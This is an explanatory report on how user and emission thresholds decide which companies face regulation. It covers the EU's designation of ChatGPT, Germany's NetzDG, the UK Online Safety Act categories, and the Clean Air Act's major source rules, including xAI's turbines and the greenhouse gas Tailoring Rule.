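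Averaging added a further delay. ChatGPT search was growing so quickly that its monthly users probably passed 45 million in early 2025, but the average for the six months to March was still below the threshold. The next average did not appear until October. A six-month average smooths out brief surges, but it also delays coverage of a service whose user numbers triple in half a year.

ChatGPT's designation took another ten months after October 2025 because the Commission first had to decide what kind of service it was. Amazon published its first figure on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated it 67 days later. ChatGPT took almost five times as long. The user count can hardly explain the difference, since OpenAI's first figure above the threshold was nearly three times the required number. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission would judge large language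 models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "on a case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported. In February 2026, Virkkunen still hoped to finish by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*.

The Commission eventually decided that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine had explored ways to bring ChatGPT under the act's strictest rules three years earlier, as they recall in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

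The Commission had wanted to avoid this kind of slow, case-by-case judgment by using a number. But a user count identifies a large service quickly only if regulators already agree on what the service is. The Commission has also not made clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Its list names ChatGPT as a whole, while OpenAI's figures cover only the search features. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission had not published the decision.

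## What did user thresholds do in Germany and the United Kingdom?

Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) five years before the EU adopted its 45 million user test. The act applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, or about one account for every forty residents. The UK later chose a test that combines the number of users with the features a service offers.

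### The German law

NetzDG required large networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to decide harder cases within seven days (Andres and Slivko, 2021, *Combating Online Hate Speech*). They also had to name a contact in Germany and publish a report twice a year, but they did not have to search for illegal posts themselves.

The maximum fine was €5 million for an individual and €50 million for a company. Regulators could punish a network for a faulty complaints system but not for a single wrong decision, because legislators did not want networks to delete every doubtful post to be safe. By September 2021, only one fine had taken legal effect, a €5 million fine against Facebook for an inaccurate report.

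The act left out news sites that are responsible for their own content, services for private communication, and services devoted to one kind of content, such as professional networks and online games. The exclusion for private communication later caused trouble over Telegram.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all online platforms since 17 February 2024, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG that May. HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024) describes the EU act as NetzDG's replacement. The EU act has no 24-hour deadline, but its basic rules on complaints about illegal content apply to hosts of every size. A German network with 1.9 million users, which NetzDG would have exempted, now has to handle such complaints.

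### Did the law reduce hate?

Andres and Slivko compared right-wing Twitter users in Germany with similar users in Austria and elsewhere, where NetzDG did not apply. They randomly sampled followers of the main far-right parties in Germany and Austria, and kept the 1,337 who had tweeted and whose country they could identify. They used Google's Perspective software to score the tweets from 0 to 1 on several measures of hatefulness.

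After the law took effect, the scores of German users' tweets about migration and religion fell by about 0.02 relative to those of users abroad. German users wrote 10% fewer hateful tweets, or about one fewer insulting tweet per person every two months. Their tweets on other subjects did not change, so a general increase in politeness is unlikely to explain the drop.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared Twitter users within Germany, using 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". Among followers of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), the country's main far-right party, the average toxicity score fell by 0.018, or about 5%, relative to other users. The comparison with Austria gave almost the same estimate, which makes both more believable.

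The researchers report a larger fall, of 19%, among the quarter of users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law. That figure is probably too high. Some of these users were in the top quarter only because they had been unusually angry in that period, and their scores would have dropped afterwards even without the law. AfD followers are a more reliable group to study, because the researchers did not select them for what they had tweeted.

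Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked at 10,080 attacks on refugees and their homes. After the law, attacks fell more in towns with more AfD followers on Facebook. They did not fall more in towns with more AfD voters, which suggests that the change came from social media rather than politics in general. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The researchers think the law may instead have made attacks harder to organise, because the effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person. But they knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases.

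The paper reports that attacks fell by 1% for each additional standard deviation in AfD followers per resident, but its figures imply a larger fall. It measures attacks on a scale that works like a logarithm only when counts are large, but the average town had 0.14 attacks a quarter. At counts that low, the estimate means about 0.01 fewer attacks a quarter, which is 7% of the average. A 5% fall in toxicity seems small for an effect of that size, so something else may have contributed.

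A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggests that the law prevented about 250 violent hate crimes a year in Germany. Lithuania accounts for 55% of the weight in that comparison, but the result holds without Lithuania.

These studies do not quantify any harm to free speech. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that people stopped discussing controversial subjects, but they note that Germany fell from third to seventeenth place in an expert index of freedom of expression between 2016 and 2020. They don't know whether the law caused the fall.

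Both studies measure the effects of the duties on large networks. Neither establishes what happened on exempt networks, or compares networks just above two million users with those just below.

### Did extremists move to exempt services?

If hateful users moved to networks without these duties, the fall in hate on Twitter would exaggerate the law's benefit. Andres and Slivko say that such moves, deletion by Twitter and self-censorship could each explain their result, and that their data cannot separate the three. They sampled people who still followed the parties in May 2020, so the sample leaves out anyone who had closed their account by then. The people in it had not left Twitter altogether, but they may have posted their worst content on other networks.

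Ordinary users did not leave the large platforms. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the law raised the number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany by 8%. They compared these sites with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, and with the same sites in other rich countries. But their traffic data are too imprecise to measure small sites, and a few thousand extremists could have left without visibly changing the totals.

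The most direct evidence comes from *Escape Routes*, a study by Hammer, Matlach and colleagues for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. They followed about 800 accounts from the German-speaking far right on the four large networks between January and May 2021, and recorded 98,272 links in the posts and in comments under the videos. Some accounts posted mild material on the large networks and linked to more extreme material elsewhere.

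About half of the links led to the large networks themselves. Telegram received 2,951, and the other 23 alternative social, video and audio services on the list received about 1,400 combined, often from very few people. For example, one Facebook page posted all 173 links to the video site 3Speak.

This is good evidence that extremists used services with little moderation while keeping their accounts on the large networks, but weak evidence that NetzDG led them to use the less moderated services. The data begin more than three years after the law took effect, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Hammer and colleagues also mention other causes, including the large networks' own stricter rules and the 2020 protests against Germany's Covid-19 measures, which drew many on the far right to Telegram.

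Telegram's main protection from the act was the exclusion for private communication, not small size. Its public channels can reach huge audiences, but for years it was unclear whether a messaging app counted as a social network under the act. The German government decided in 2021 that it did. In October 2022, the Federal Office of Justice fined Telegram €5.125 million, of which €4.25 million was for having no proper way to report illegal posts and €875,000 was for not naming a representative in Germany. The act applied only above two million users, so the office must have concluded that Telegram had passed that number.

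A better test would compare how much the far right in Germany and Austria used small networks before and after October 2017. The German evidence supports the claim that the law modestly reduced hate on large networks, but we don't yet know how much of that hate reappeared on small ones.

### The UK's combination of users and features

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services of all sizes to act against illegal content, and against content harmful to children where children are likely to see it. It places extra duties on services in three categories. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, sets out these categories in its *Register of categorised services*.

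| Category | Monthly UK users | Required features | Services, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 34 million, or | Recommender system | 11 in total |
| | over 7 million | Recommender system and a way to share posts | |
| 2A | Over 7 million | Search engine, with an exception for some specialist ones | 4 |
| 2B | Over 3 million | Direct messages | 24 |

Category 1 services have the most duties. They must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users. They must also protect journalism and political debate, act against fraudulent advertising and enforce their own terms of use. According to the UK Government (2024), they must also offer adults optional tools to avoid certain kinds of harmful but legal content.

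Ministers took the Category 1 numbers from Ofcom's *Categorisation research and advice*. The numbers were meant to identify services where a post can spread easily, quickly and widely. Ofcom reasoned that a recommender system is enough to spread posts this way if the service reaches about half the UK population, or 34 million people. If it reaches only about a tenth, or 7 million, users also need to be able to pass posts on.

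This follows Bradford's advice to measure something that rises with the benefit of regulating. A user count alone doesn't distinguish a site where people look up train times from one that recommends videos to them. But a feature is harder to define than a number, and the definition of a recommender system soon caused a dispute.

### Small but risky services

Ministers at first disliked Ofcom's proposal. Internal government papers quoted in the High Court judgment *Wikimedia v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2025) show that in March 2024 the minister in charge worried that Category 1 would probably include Amazon but not Pornhub, and that "small but risky services are not covered".

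The act would have allowed a different choice, because it lets a category depend on a service's features alone. *Categorisation of services in the Online Safety Act* describes how members of both houses of Parliament had raised the problem of small, harmful platforms, with more success in the House of Lords. But officials told the minister that Category 1 was for services with a strong influence on public debate, and that other parts of the act dealt with pornography and children. By May, the minister had come round to Ofcom's advice. The next government reconsidered suicide forums that summer, then approved Ofcom's conditions in September 2024.

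Critics of this choice can point to a gap in the law, because the number of users is a poor guide to the danger each user faces. Parliament had removed the bill's general rules on content that is legal but harmful to adults and replaced them with the Category 1 duties. A small forum therefore has none of those duties, even if it draws vulnerable adults into self-destructive behaviour without breaking the law.

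The government's best defence is that the Category 1 duties would do little on such a forum. People who visit it for harmful material are unlikely to switch on a filter that hides it, and a duty to enforce the forum's own terms achieves nothing if the terms allow the material. Small services must also still follow the rules on illegal content, and Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) say the regulator can take enforcement action against them. This defence is weaker for a small, general discussion site with careless moderators, where many users would want a filter.

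### Wikipedia's challenge

The conditions could also include Wikipedia, which officials had not expected. About 26 million people in the UK read it each month. The regulations define a recommender system as one that uses algorithms to affect how users may encounter other users' content. Wikipedia's New Pages Feed, which sorts new articles so that volunteers can check them, arguably fits this definition, even though most readers never see it.

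The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, and one of its volunteer editors went to court in 2025, arguing that identity checks would not work on an encyclopedia where one article may combine the work of hundreds of anonymous people. The foundation received 664 requests to remove material across all its sites in 2024 and had to comply with four. TikTok took down 63,723 items that year, after 375,899 reports of illegal content.

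The foundation said it might have to cap its UK audience to stay below 7 million, which would shut out about three-quarters of its readers. The cap would have been an unusually open case of avoiding a threshold, by a charity with no profits to protect. It would also have harmed the public, because nobody had shown that Wikipedia's readers were at much risk.

Officials had already considered leaving Wikipedia out by exempting charities or sites without paid advertising, or by counting only recommender systems that are "integral" to a service. They rejected these ideas because they knew too little about how such systems work and feared creating loopholes. A junior minister, Baroness Jones, agreed only "reluctantly", and wrote that the act left ministers little choice.

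Johnson dismissed the challenge on 11 August 2025. The judge accepted that the conditions were imperfect and might cover services where posts do not spread quickly. But nobody had offered a better definition that was ready to use, and a government may choose a broad rule over a more precise one.

The foundation also argued that fixed lines suit systems such as welfare benefits, where officials must make huge numbers of decisions, but not a category with fewer than 20 members. Amazon made much the same argument against the EU's threshold. Johnson agreed in general but held that Parliament had already decided the matter, because the act requires conditions based on users and features and does not let a regulator pick services one by one.

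The foundation lost, but Johnson warned that the ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia. If Wikipedia could not operate under the duties, ministers might have to change the conditions or exempt such services. Johnson also listed several ways Ofcom might read the regulations to exclude Wikipedia.

### The 2026 register

Ofcom published its register in July 2026, and Wikipedia is not in any category. In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Bradley-Schmieg (2026), a lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, attributes this to "a novel reading of the law". Ofcom has not yet published its own reasons.

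Amazon's shop is not on the register either, so the minister's 2024 worry proved wrong about Amazon, but it was right about Pornhub, which is only in Category 2B, and about small but risky services, which are in no category. Telegram is also missing from the register, although Ofcom is still assessing a few services it does not name.

ChatGPT Search is in Category 2A, along with Google Search, Bing and an AI search tool on Facebook. Ofcom says that OpenAI's extra duties apply to the search engine and its results, and that it has not decided that they apply to the rest of the chatbot. The European Commission has been less clear about how much of ChatGPT its designation covers.

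Wikipedia does appear on a separate list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which have no extra duties. Ofcom lists a service there if it has 75% of the users needed for Category 1. That means 25.5 million users at the higher threshold, or 5.25 million at the lower one if the service also has a recommender system and a way to share posts. The other services on the list are Threads, iMessage and Messenger.

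Wikipedia is on the list because its estimated audience is above the 25.5 million figure, though only by about 2%. The listing does not mean that Ofcom thinks Wikipedia has a recommender system. Wikipedia has far more than 7 million users, so it would already be in Category 1 if Ofcom had found both a recommender system and a way to share posts. The foundation still regards the listing as a threat because Ofcom could change its interpretation, so the foundation wants a permanent exemption.

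Parliament created the list so Ofcom could watch fast-growing services and add them to Category 1 without delay. An early warning is useful when a service needs time to prepare, and it imposes little burden. But Ofcom normally averages users over six months, which causes the same delay as in the EU. The list also covers only Category 1, so a search engine growing as fast as ChatGPT's would not appear on it.

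The register has had little practical effect so far. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* (2026) reports that duties on free expression and privacy began on 10 July. Duties on filters and fraudulent advertising must wait for codes of practice, which Ofcom has promised by mid-2027. It is therefore too early to know whether services will limit their user numbers or remove features to avoid a category.

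### Picking a number to pick companies

Wikimedia complained that the UK's conditions covered more than the companies ministers had in mind. Legislators have also been accused of choosing a threshold to target particular companies. A 2021 Texas law banned social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Trade groups representing the large platforms sued, arguing that the threshold singled out companies the state's politicians disliked. As evidence, they cited legislators' rejection of a 25 million threshold meant to include Parler and Gab, two networks popular with conservatives. The Supreme Court sent the case back to lower courts in 2024 without deciding whether the law had singled out the large platforms in this way.

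Before British ministers approved the conditions, officials also gave them a list of the companies they were likely to regulate. Ofcom had tried to avoid targeting particular firms by using data that did not identify them. But it also estimated that 12 to 16 services would qualify for Category 1, and cited that total as a sign that its thresholds were about right.

So few services are that large that whoever sets a threshold can hardly avoid knowing which companies it will cover, and knowing this does not prove that anyone chose the number to hurt them. A stated reason for the number makes it easier to test whether someone did. Ofcom's figures of half and a tenth of the population are round and somewhat arbitrary, but they relate to how far a post can spread and would be the same whichever companies were above them.

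## How do plants stay below the Clean Air Act's major source line?

The Clean Air Act classifies plants by the pollution they could emit in a year (their potential to emit), whereas user thresholds are based on how many people actually use a service. A plant's owner can therefore get below the major source threshold by accepting a limit on how the plant runs. Such a plant is called a synthetic minor source. In 2019 the United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources, according to *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021), an audit by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

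### What makes a source major

There are three permit programmes for major sources, each with its own threshold.

| Programme | Plants covered | Threshold, tons a year | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title V | All operating major sources | 100 of a regulated pollutant, or less where the air is poor; 10 of one hazardous pollutant; 25 of all hazardous pollutants together | A single permit listing all the plant's duties, with monitoring, records and reports |
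| Prevention of Significant Deterioration | New or modified plants where the air meets federal standards | 250, or 100 in 28 listed industries | Best available control technology |
| Nonattainment New Source Review | New or modified plants where the air fails them | 100, or less where the air is worse | Lowest achievable emission rate |

The same plant can be major under one programme and minor under another. For example, a new factory that can emit 150 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area with clean air needs a Title V permit, but it does not need the permit for new plants unless it belongs to one of the 28 industries.

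The difference matters because Title V mainly collects duties that a plant already has and adds monitoring, while the two programmes for new plants can require expensive equipment. Under the clean-air programme, a developer must also get the permit before building and show with a computer model that the plant will not push pollution above federal standards.

The thresholds suit ordinary pollutants, which plants emit by the ton or the hundred tons, but fit greenhouse gases badly.

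### Potential to emit

For a single machine,

potential to emit = pounds per hour × hours per year ÷ 2,000,

since an American ton is 2,000 pounds. Take a generator that emits 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour (an invented but convenient rate). A year has 8,760 hours, so without any limit its potential is

40 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 175 tons,

and it is a major source under Title V even if the owner plans to run it for one week a year. If the permit forbids more than 500 hours of use, the potential falls to

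40 × 500 ÷ 2,000 = 10 tons.

The generator is now a synthetic minor source. A much looser limit of 4,900 hours would also have been enough, because it would keep emissions to 98 tons. An owner who never meant to run the generator for more than 4,000 hours would give up nothing by accepting that limit.

Permits can also limit how much a plant produces, how much fuel it burns or how much it emits, or require it to run pollution controls. One natural gas site in the 2021 audit could have emitted 1,127 tons a year of volatile organic compounds, which help form smog. Its owner could install a device that burns off 95% of them, leaving 56 tons.

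### Bunching below 10, 25 and 100 tons

Ozaltun and colleagues collected permit data for 46,348 plants in nine states, from the 1990s to the 2020s. About half of the data come from Illinois, so the results may not hold for the whole country. They found substantial bunching in potential to emit just below 100 tons, the threshold for most of these plants. Where the threshold was 25 or 10 tons, plants bunched just below that number instead, so a general preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the pattern.

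Their model resembles the one Garicano and colleagues used for French firms. A plant that becomes a major source pays a fixed cost plus a higher cost for each ton of pollution. In the model, the gap runs from about 100 to 124 tons. Above the gap, there are 13% fewer plants of each size than the pattern among smaller plants would predict. As in France, this lasting drop suggests that part of the burden grows with size.

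Plants that stay below the line also avoid some scrutiny. The researchers combined inspections, compliance certificates, violations and penalties into an enforcement index, which was about half a standard deviation higher for major sources than for minor ones.

The study does not yet give a reliable figure for what the rules cost. Its September 2025 slides describe the calculations as preliminary and postpone a comparison with other policies, such as a different threshold. The slides put the cost of polluting at $364 a ton for nitrogen oxides and $2,961 a ton for particulate matter. For volatile organic compounds, one slide gives $1,822 a ton and another gives roughly $1,000 with a question mark.

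The three detailed figures contain no separate evidence on how hard each pollutant is to control. The calculation starts from the same average payroll for all three pollutants and divides by the average plant's emissions of each, so multiplying each figure by those emissions gives about $23,700 every time. The price for particulate matter is eight times the price for nitrogen oxides only because the average plant emits an eighth as much particulate matter.

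### Can anyone enforce the limits?

A synthetic minor source counts as minor only because its permit limits its emissions, so those limits have to work. State and local agencies write most of these permits. In its guidance, the EPA tells them to give each limit a sound technical basis, a time period short enough for compliance to be checked, and a stated method of checking it. But the 2021 audit found that EPA offices did not routinely read the permits. Staff in one region said that headquarters had told them to concentrate on major sources.

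The auditors examined 30 permits for 16 natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, and 23 departed from the guidance. Of the 523 limits in those permits, 96 lacked enough supporting evidence to show whether they were accurate. (The figure in the audit's summary is 102 of 529.) Fifty-five limits had too little monitoring to show whether pollution controls worked as well as assumed in the permit, and 26 had no method for checking compliance.

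A site can cross the major source line if its control device works even slightly less well than assumed. The site with 1,127 tons of potential emissions needs its device to destroy at least 91.2% of them to stay below 100 tons. At 60%, it would emit 451 tons. EPA researchers found a device working at 60% at one of eight sites they studied in 2014. Many sites have less room for error. At another site, with permitted emissions of 95.05 tons, running one of the four devices at 60% for six days could push the total above 100 tons.

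Colorado's regulators replied that companies' own field tests show the devices meet 95% most of the time. The auditors had no measurements of their own. They showed that a site could become a major source without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens.

The audit cites a 2018 study by the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, which found that 7 of 21 wood pellet plants had exceeded their permit limits. Many of the permits only required the plant to emit less than 249 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, one ton below the threshold for new plants. A federal court had held in 1988 that blanket limits of this kind are unenforceable in practice. An inspector can check records of operating hours or wood deliveries, but cannot measure a year's emissions in one visit. After further testing, Louisiana decided that two of its pellet plants needed major source permits.

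Plants close to the threshold deserve the most attention. The EPA labels a synthetic minor source an "SM-80" if its permit allows it to emit at least 80% of the major source threshold. The label is similar to Ofcom's "emerging" list, but the EPA also expects state agencies to inspect SM-80s every five years.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight* (2024) found that two of the biggest agencies kept no list of such plants. Auditors checked 167 of Texas's roughly 54,000 files for two types of minor source permit and found 18 plants that appeared to qualify. Texas had not visited 11 of them between 2017 and 2022. The South Coast air district, in the Los Angeles area, supplied a list of 109 plants with potential emissions at or above 80% of the threshold. It had not inspected 27 of them between 2016 and 2021.

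Texas responded that no law requires it to track these plants, which is correct, because the EPA's inspection strategy is only guidance. South Coast denied that its 109 plants were SM-80s, and the EPA's regional office agreed, adding that 41 of them had closed. But South Coast's records showed inspections at some of these after their supposed closing dates. The auditors did not choose the Texas files at random, so nobody can estimate a state total from the 18.

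The EPA accepted all five recommendations of the 2021 audit and promised to carry them out by the end of 2024, but as of May 2024 it had not finished any of them.

### Do the limits cut pollution anyway?

The case for synthetic minor permits is that their limits reduce pollution, often more cheaply than the full major source rules would. The gas site that installs a device to avoid major source status emits about a twentieth of what it could have emitted. The public gets most of the benefit of regulation, and the owner avoids the slower, more expensive major source permit.

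How much the public gains from such a limit depends on what the plant would otherwise have had to do. Suppose a new factory in an area with poor air would emit 150 tons, and the strictest controls would reduce that to 30. If the owner accepts a limit of 95 tons instead, emissions fall by 55 tons rather than 120, and the public is worse off than if the factory had become a major source. But if the factory already existed and faced only Title V, which adds few controls of its own, the 55-ton reduction would be a clear gain.

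A limit might also leave emissions unchanged. A factory with the potential to emit 150 tons might emit only 30, a typical share. It could accept a limit of 95 tons and go on emitting 30. Its emissions would then be 32% of its potential instead of 20%, only because the limit lowered its potential to 95 tons.

If most plants just below the threshold had done this, they would emit a visibly larger share of their potential emissions than plants just above it. In the data from Ozaltun and colleagues, the average share stays between about 18% and 22% on both sides. This suggests that many plants below the threshold actually emit less, but the evidence is indirect because these plants may differ from those above it in other ways.

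The same argument has divided regulators over plants that are already major. Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026) explains that, since 2 January 2026, the EPA has again let any major source of hazardous pollutants become a minor one (an "area source") and follow the looser standards. Congress had struck down a 2024 rule that restricted this.

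If a plant can leave major source status by cutting its emissions, one that emits 12 tons of a hazardous pollutant has a reason to cut to 9. But a plant that major source controls already hold to 2 tons could also reclassify, run its controls less and let emissions rise to 9. The effect on pollution depends on how many plants of each kind there are and whether their new permits require the old controls.

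### When several units count as one source

Under the Clean Air Act's aggregation rule, several units count as a single source if they belong to the same broad industrial group, stand on the same or adjacent land, and are controlled by the same company or person.

Each condition is open to dispute. Two sites a mile apart may or may not count as adjacent, and a company may control its supplier's equipment through a contract without owning it. Timing matters too, because a company can seek a permit for one part of a plant now and another later.

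A plant can stay below the line by dividing one project among several permits, which is called project splitting. ITC, which owns a tank terminal in Houston, had a permit for a first group of chemical tanks at 24.9 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, just under the local threshold of 25. It then applied to add a second group under a separate minor permit. Inside Climate News reports that the state's own reviewer thought ITC appeared to be evading federal law by dividing one major facility between nominally separate minor permits. Project splitting also causes disputes over environmental assessments of roads and housing.

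### Backup generators at data centres

A data centre normally takes its power from the grid and keeps diesel generators for emergencies. EPA staff told the auditors in 2021 that regulators should assume an emergency generator runs for about 500 hours a year, rather than all 8,760, and should write that limit into the permit of a synthetic minor source. Colorado left emergency generators out of permits unless their potential emissions put the whole site over the threshold.

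One generator from the earlier example would have a potential of 10 tons on this assumption. A data centre with 30 of them would have 300 tons, enough to make it a major source under all three programmes. Its owner could avoid this by accepting a limit of 160 hours for each generator, which would bring the total to 96 tons. Where the threshold is 25 tons, the limit would have to be about 40 hours.

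Such limits barely affect a data centre in a normal year, since it runs its generators mainly to test them. But a two-day power cut would use up the 40 hours, and the owner would then have to choose between breaking the permit and switching off the computers.

Common control is the condition most likely to cause trouble. If a landlord owns all 30 generators, they clearly form one source. If two tenants each own and run 15, the generators may count as two sources emitting 150 tons each. Both would be below the 250-ton threshold for a new plant in an area with clean air, although the neighbours would be exposed to the same 300 tons of emissions.

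### xAI's turbines

Some AI companies now generate their own power rather than wait for a grid connection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has used gas turbines to power its Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), xAI first ran turbines without permits for Colossus 1 in Memphis, then installed 27 more in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025 to power Colossus 2, again without an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation with members who live near the turbines, sued in April 2026.

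According to the complaint, the Southaven plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The area meets federal air standards, so the threshold for a new plant is 250 tons. Each turbine averages about 63 tons, which would be minor on its own, but four together exceed the threshold. In Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the plaintiffs' lawyers also estimate up to 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde. Formaldehyde is a hazardous pollutant, so its threshold is 10 tons.

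xAI could hardly have made this plant a synthetic minor source, because a limit on hours would have left the data centre without power for most of the year. Its defence was that the turbines did not count at all. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that they would be exempt from permits, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. As in Nvidia's deal with Groq, the legal form would have put the size at zero.

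The word "mobile" fits these machines only loosely. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The complaint also cites the EPA's existing emission standards for turbines, which define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle so that it can be moved. The EPA issued new turbine standards in January 2026, and Earthjustice says the agency ruled then that turbines like xAI's need permits before they can run.

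xAI's better argument is about fairness. It had asked the responsible regulator, received an answer and relied on it. A numerical threshold gives companies less certainty if a court can later reject the regulator's reading. On the other hand, a state regulator that could exempt a 495-megawatt power plant because it arrived on trailers could exempt almost anything.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on 30 October 2026 that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but held that that position did not bind the court. The ruling denied xAI's motion to dismiss but did not decide whether xAI broke the law. Stan reports that the penalty could reach $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million. The plaintiffs also want the court to order the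 best available pollution controls, which may matter more to the company than the fine.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the pollution suit against xAI and have it dismissed, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon. In October the judge let the government join but refused to let it end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

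Meanwhile the plant has grown. Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven, which the NAACP (2026) and two local groups appealed in April. Meyer (2026), who directs litigation for the plaintiffs' lawyers, says in *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution* that xAI was running 59 turbines there without permits by June. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged nitrogen oxide emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year, three times the figure in the complaint. The extra turbines explain only part of the increase. At the complaint's average of 63 tons each, 59 turbines would emit about 3,700 tons, so either the newer ones are larger or the two estimates rest on different assumptions.

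### Building first and telling the neighbours

Southaven also shows why a major source is supposed to get its permit before construction, while its design is still easy to change. xAI's turbines were running before any court had considered whether they needed a permit, and a judge deciding whether to stop them must now weigh the effect on a working data centre.

In 2026 the EPA made proposals on building before a permit is issued and on public notice for minor source permits. The more a developer can build before the permit arrives, the harder it is for a regulator to refuse it, or to decide late in the process that a supposed minor source is really a major one.

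Public notice matters most for synthetic minor sources, because so few officials check their permits. EPA regulations have generally required agencies to publish a proposed permit and give people 30 days to comment. The 2021 audit found that Oklahoma did not do this for individual synthetic minor permits, although the state had passed new rules to fix the problem. EPA staff thought other states might have the same problem. Neighbours who never hear of a permit cannot point out that the plant's 30 generators have no limit on their hours, or that the same company owns the site next door.

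## What happens when a fixed threshold meets a new pollutant?

Congress set the Clean Air Act's thresholds at 100 and 250 tons a year for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, and usually only a large plant emits that much of them. But a school or an apartment block can emit that much carbon dioxide from its boiler. When greenhouse gases came under the act's permit programmes in 2011, the existing thresholds would have made millions of ordinary buildings major sources. The EPA raised the thresholds itself to avoid this, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it had no power to do so.

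### One boiler, two pollutants

When Congress chose its thresholds, it had an EPA memorandum from the 1970s that listed how much each kind of plant polluted. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) describes this memorandum. According to the memorandum, a typical small boiler burned 1.3 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour and emitted 2 tons of pollution a year. The agency was glad that "most truly small boilers" would escape the programme.

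Suppose that boiler burns natural gas. A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,020 Btu, so at full power all year the boiler would burn

1,300,000 ÷ 1,020 × 8,760 ≈ 11.2 million cubic feet.

For each million cubic feet, a small boiler without pollution controls emits 100 pounds of nitrogen oxides and 120,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, according to EPA's *Natural Gas Combustion* (2026). Its potential to emit is therefore

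nitrogen oxides: 11.2 × 100 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.6 tons,

carbon dioxide: 11.2 × 120,000 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 670 tons.

The boiler's emissions are far below the threshold for nitrogen oxides but well above it for carbon dioxide. Even a boiler of 0.5 million Btu an hour would reach 250 tons of carbon dioxide.

Counting potential rather than actual emissions made the problem worse, because heating boilers run at full power for only a small part of the year. The EPA assumed that a typical commercial building uses 15% of its boiler's capacity, in which case this boiler would actually emit about 100 tons. Using actual emissions, state and local agencies expected ten times as many construction permits, whereas the EPA's first estimate, based on potential emissions, was 140 times as many.

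### How a rule about cars reached buildings

In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the EPA concluded in its "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. It then set emission standards for new cars, which took effect on 2 January 2011.

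The Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of "any air pollutant". The EPA had long read this to mean any pollutant it regulates under some part of the act. Once it regulated greenhouse gases from cars, under that reading the permit programmes covered every building that could emit 100 or 250 tons of those gases a year.

The EPA estimated that about 6.1 million sources would need an operating permit under Title V, up from 15,000. About 82,000 projects a year would need a construction permit for a new or modified plant, up from at most 800. Permitting agencies would have to spend $22.5 billion a year instead of $74 million. Operating permits alone would take 460 million hours of work a year for three years, equivalent to 230,000 full-time staff. An average shop or apartment building would pay $23,200 for its operating permit and another $59,000 if it needed a construction permit,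 before the cost of any equipment. The EPA expected construction permits to take a decade or longer.

These estimates are probably too high. The EPA assumed that no owner would accept a limit to become a synthetic minor source, because it had no data on how many could. The boiler in the example could get below 100 tons with a limit of 1,300 hours at full power, roughly what a typical commercial building uses anyway. But someone would have to write and check each of those limits too. Even if the EPA's figure were ten times too high, there would still be 600,000 operating permits, or 40 times the existing number.

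### The EPA's replacement numbers

The Tailoring Rule of June 2010 phased in permit requirements for greenhouse gases. From January 2011, a project that already needed a construction permit because of another pollutant also had to use the best available control technology for greenhouse gases if it would add at least 75,000 tons of them a year. From July 2011, a plant that could emit 100,000 tons a year became a major source because of its greenhouse gases alone, and it also needed a permit for any modification that added 75,000 tons.

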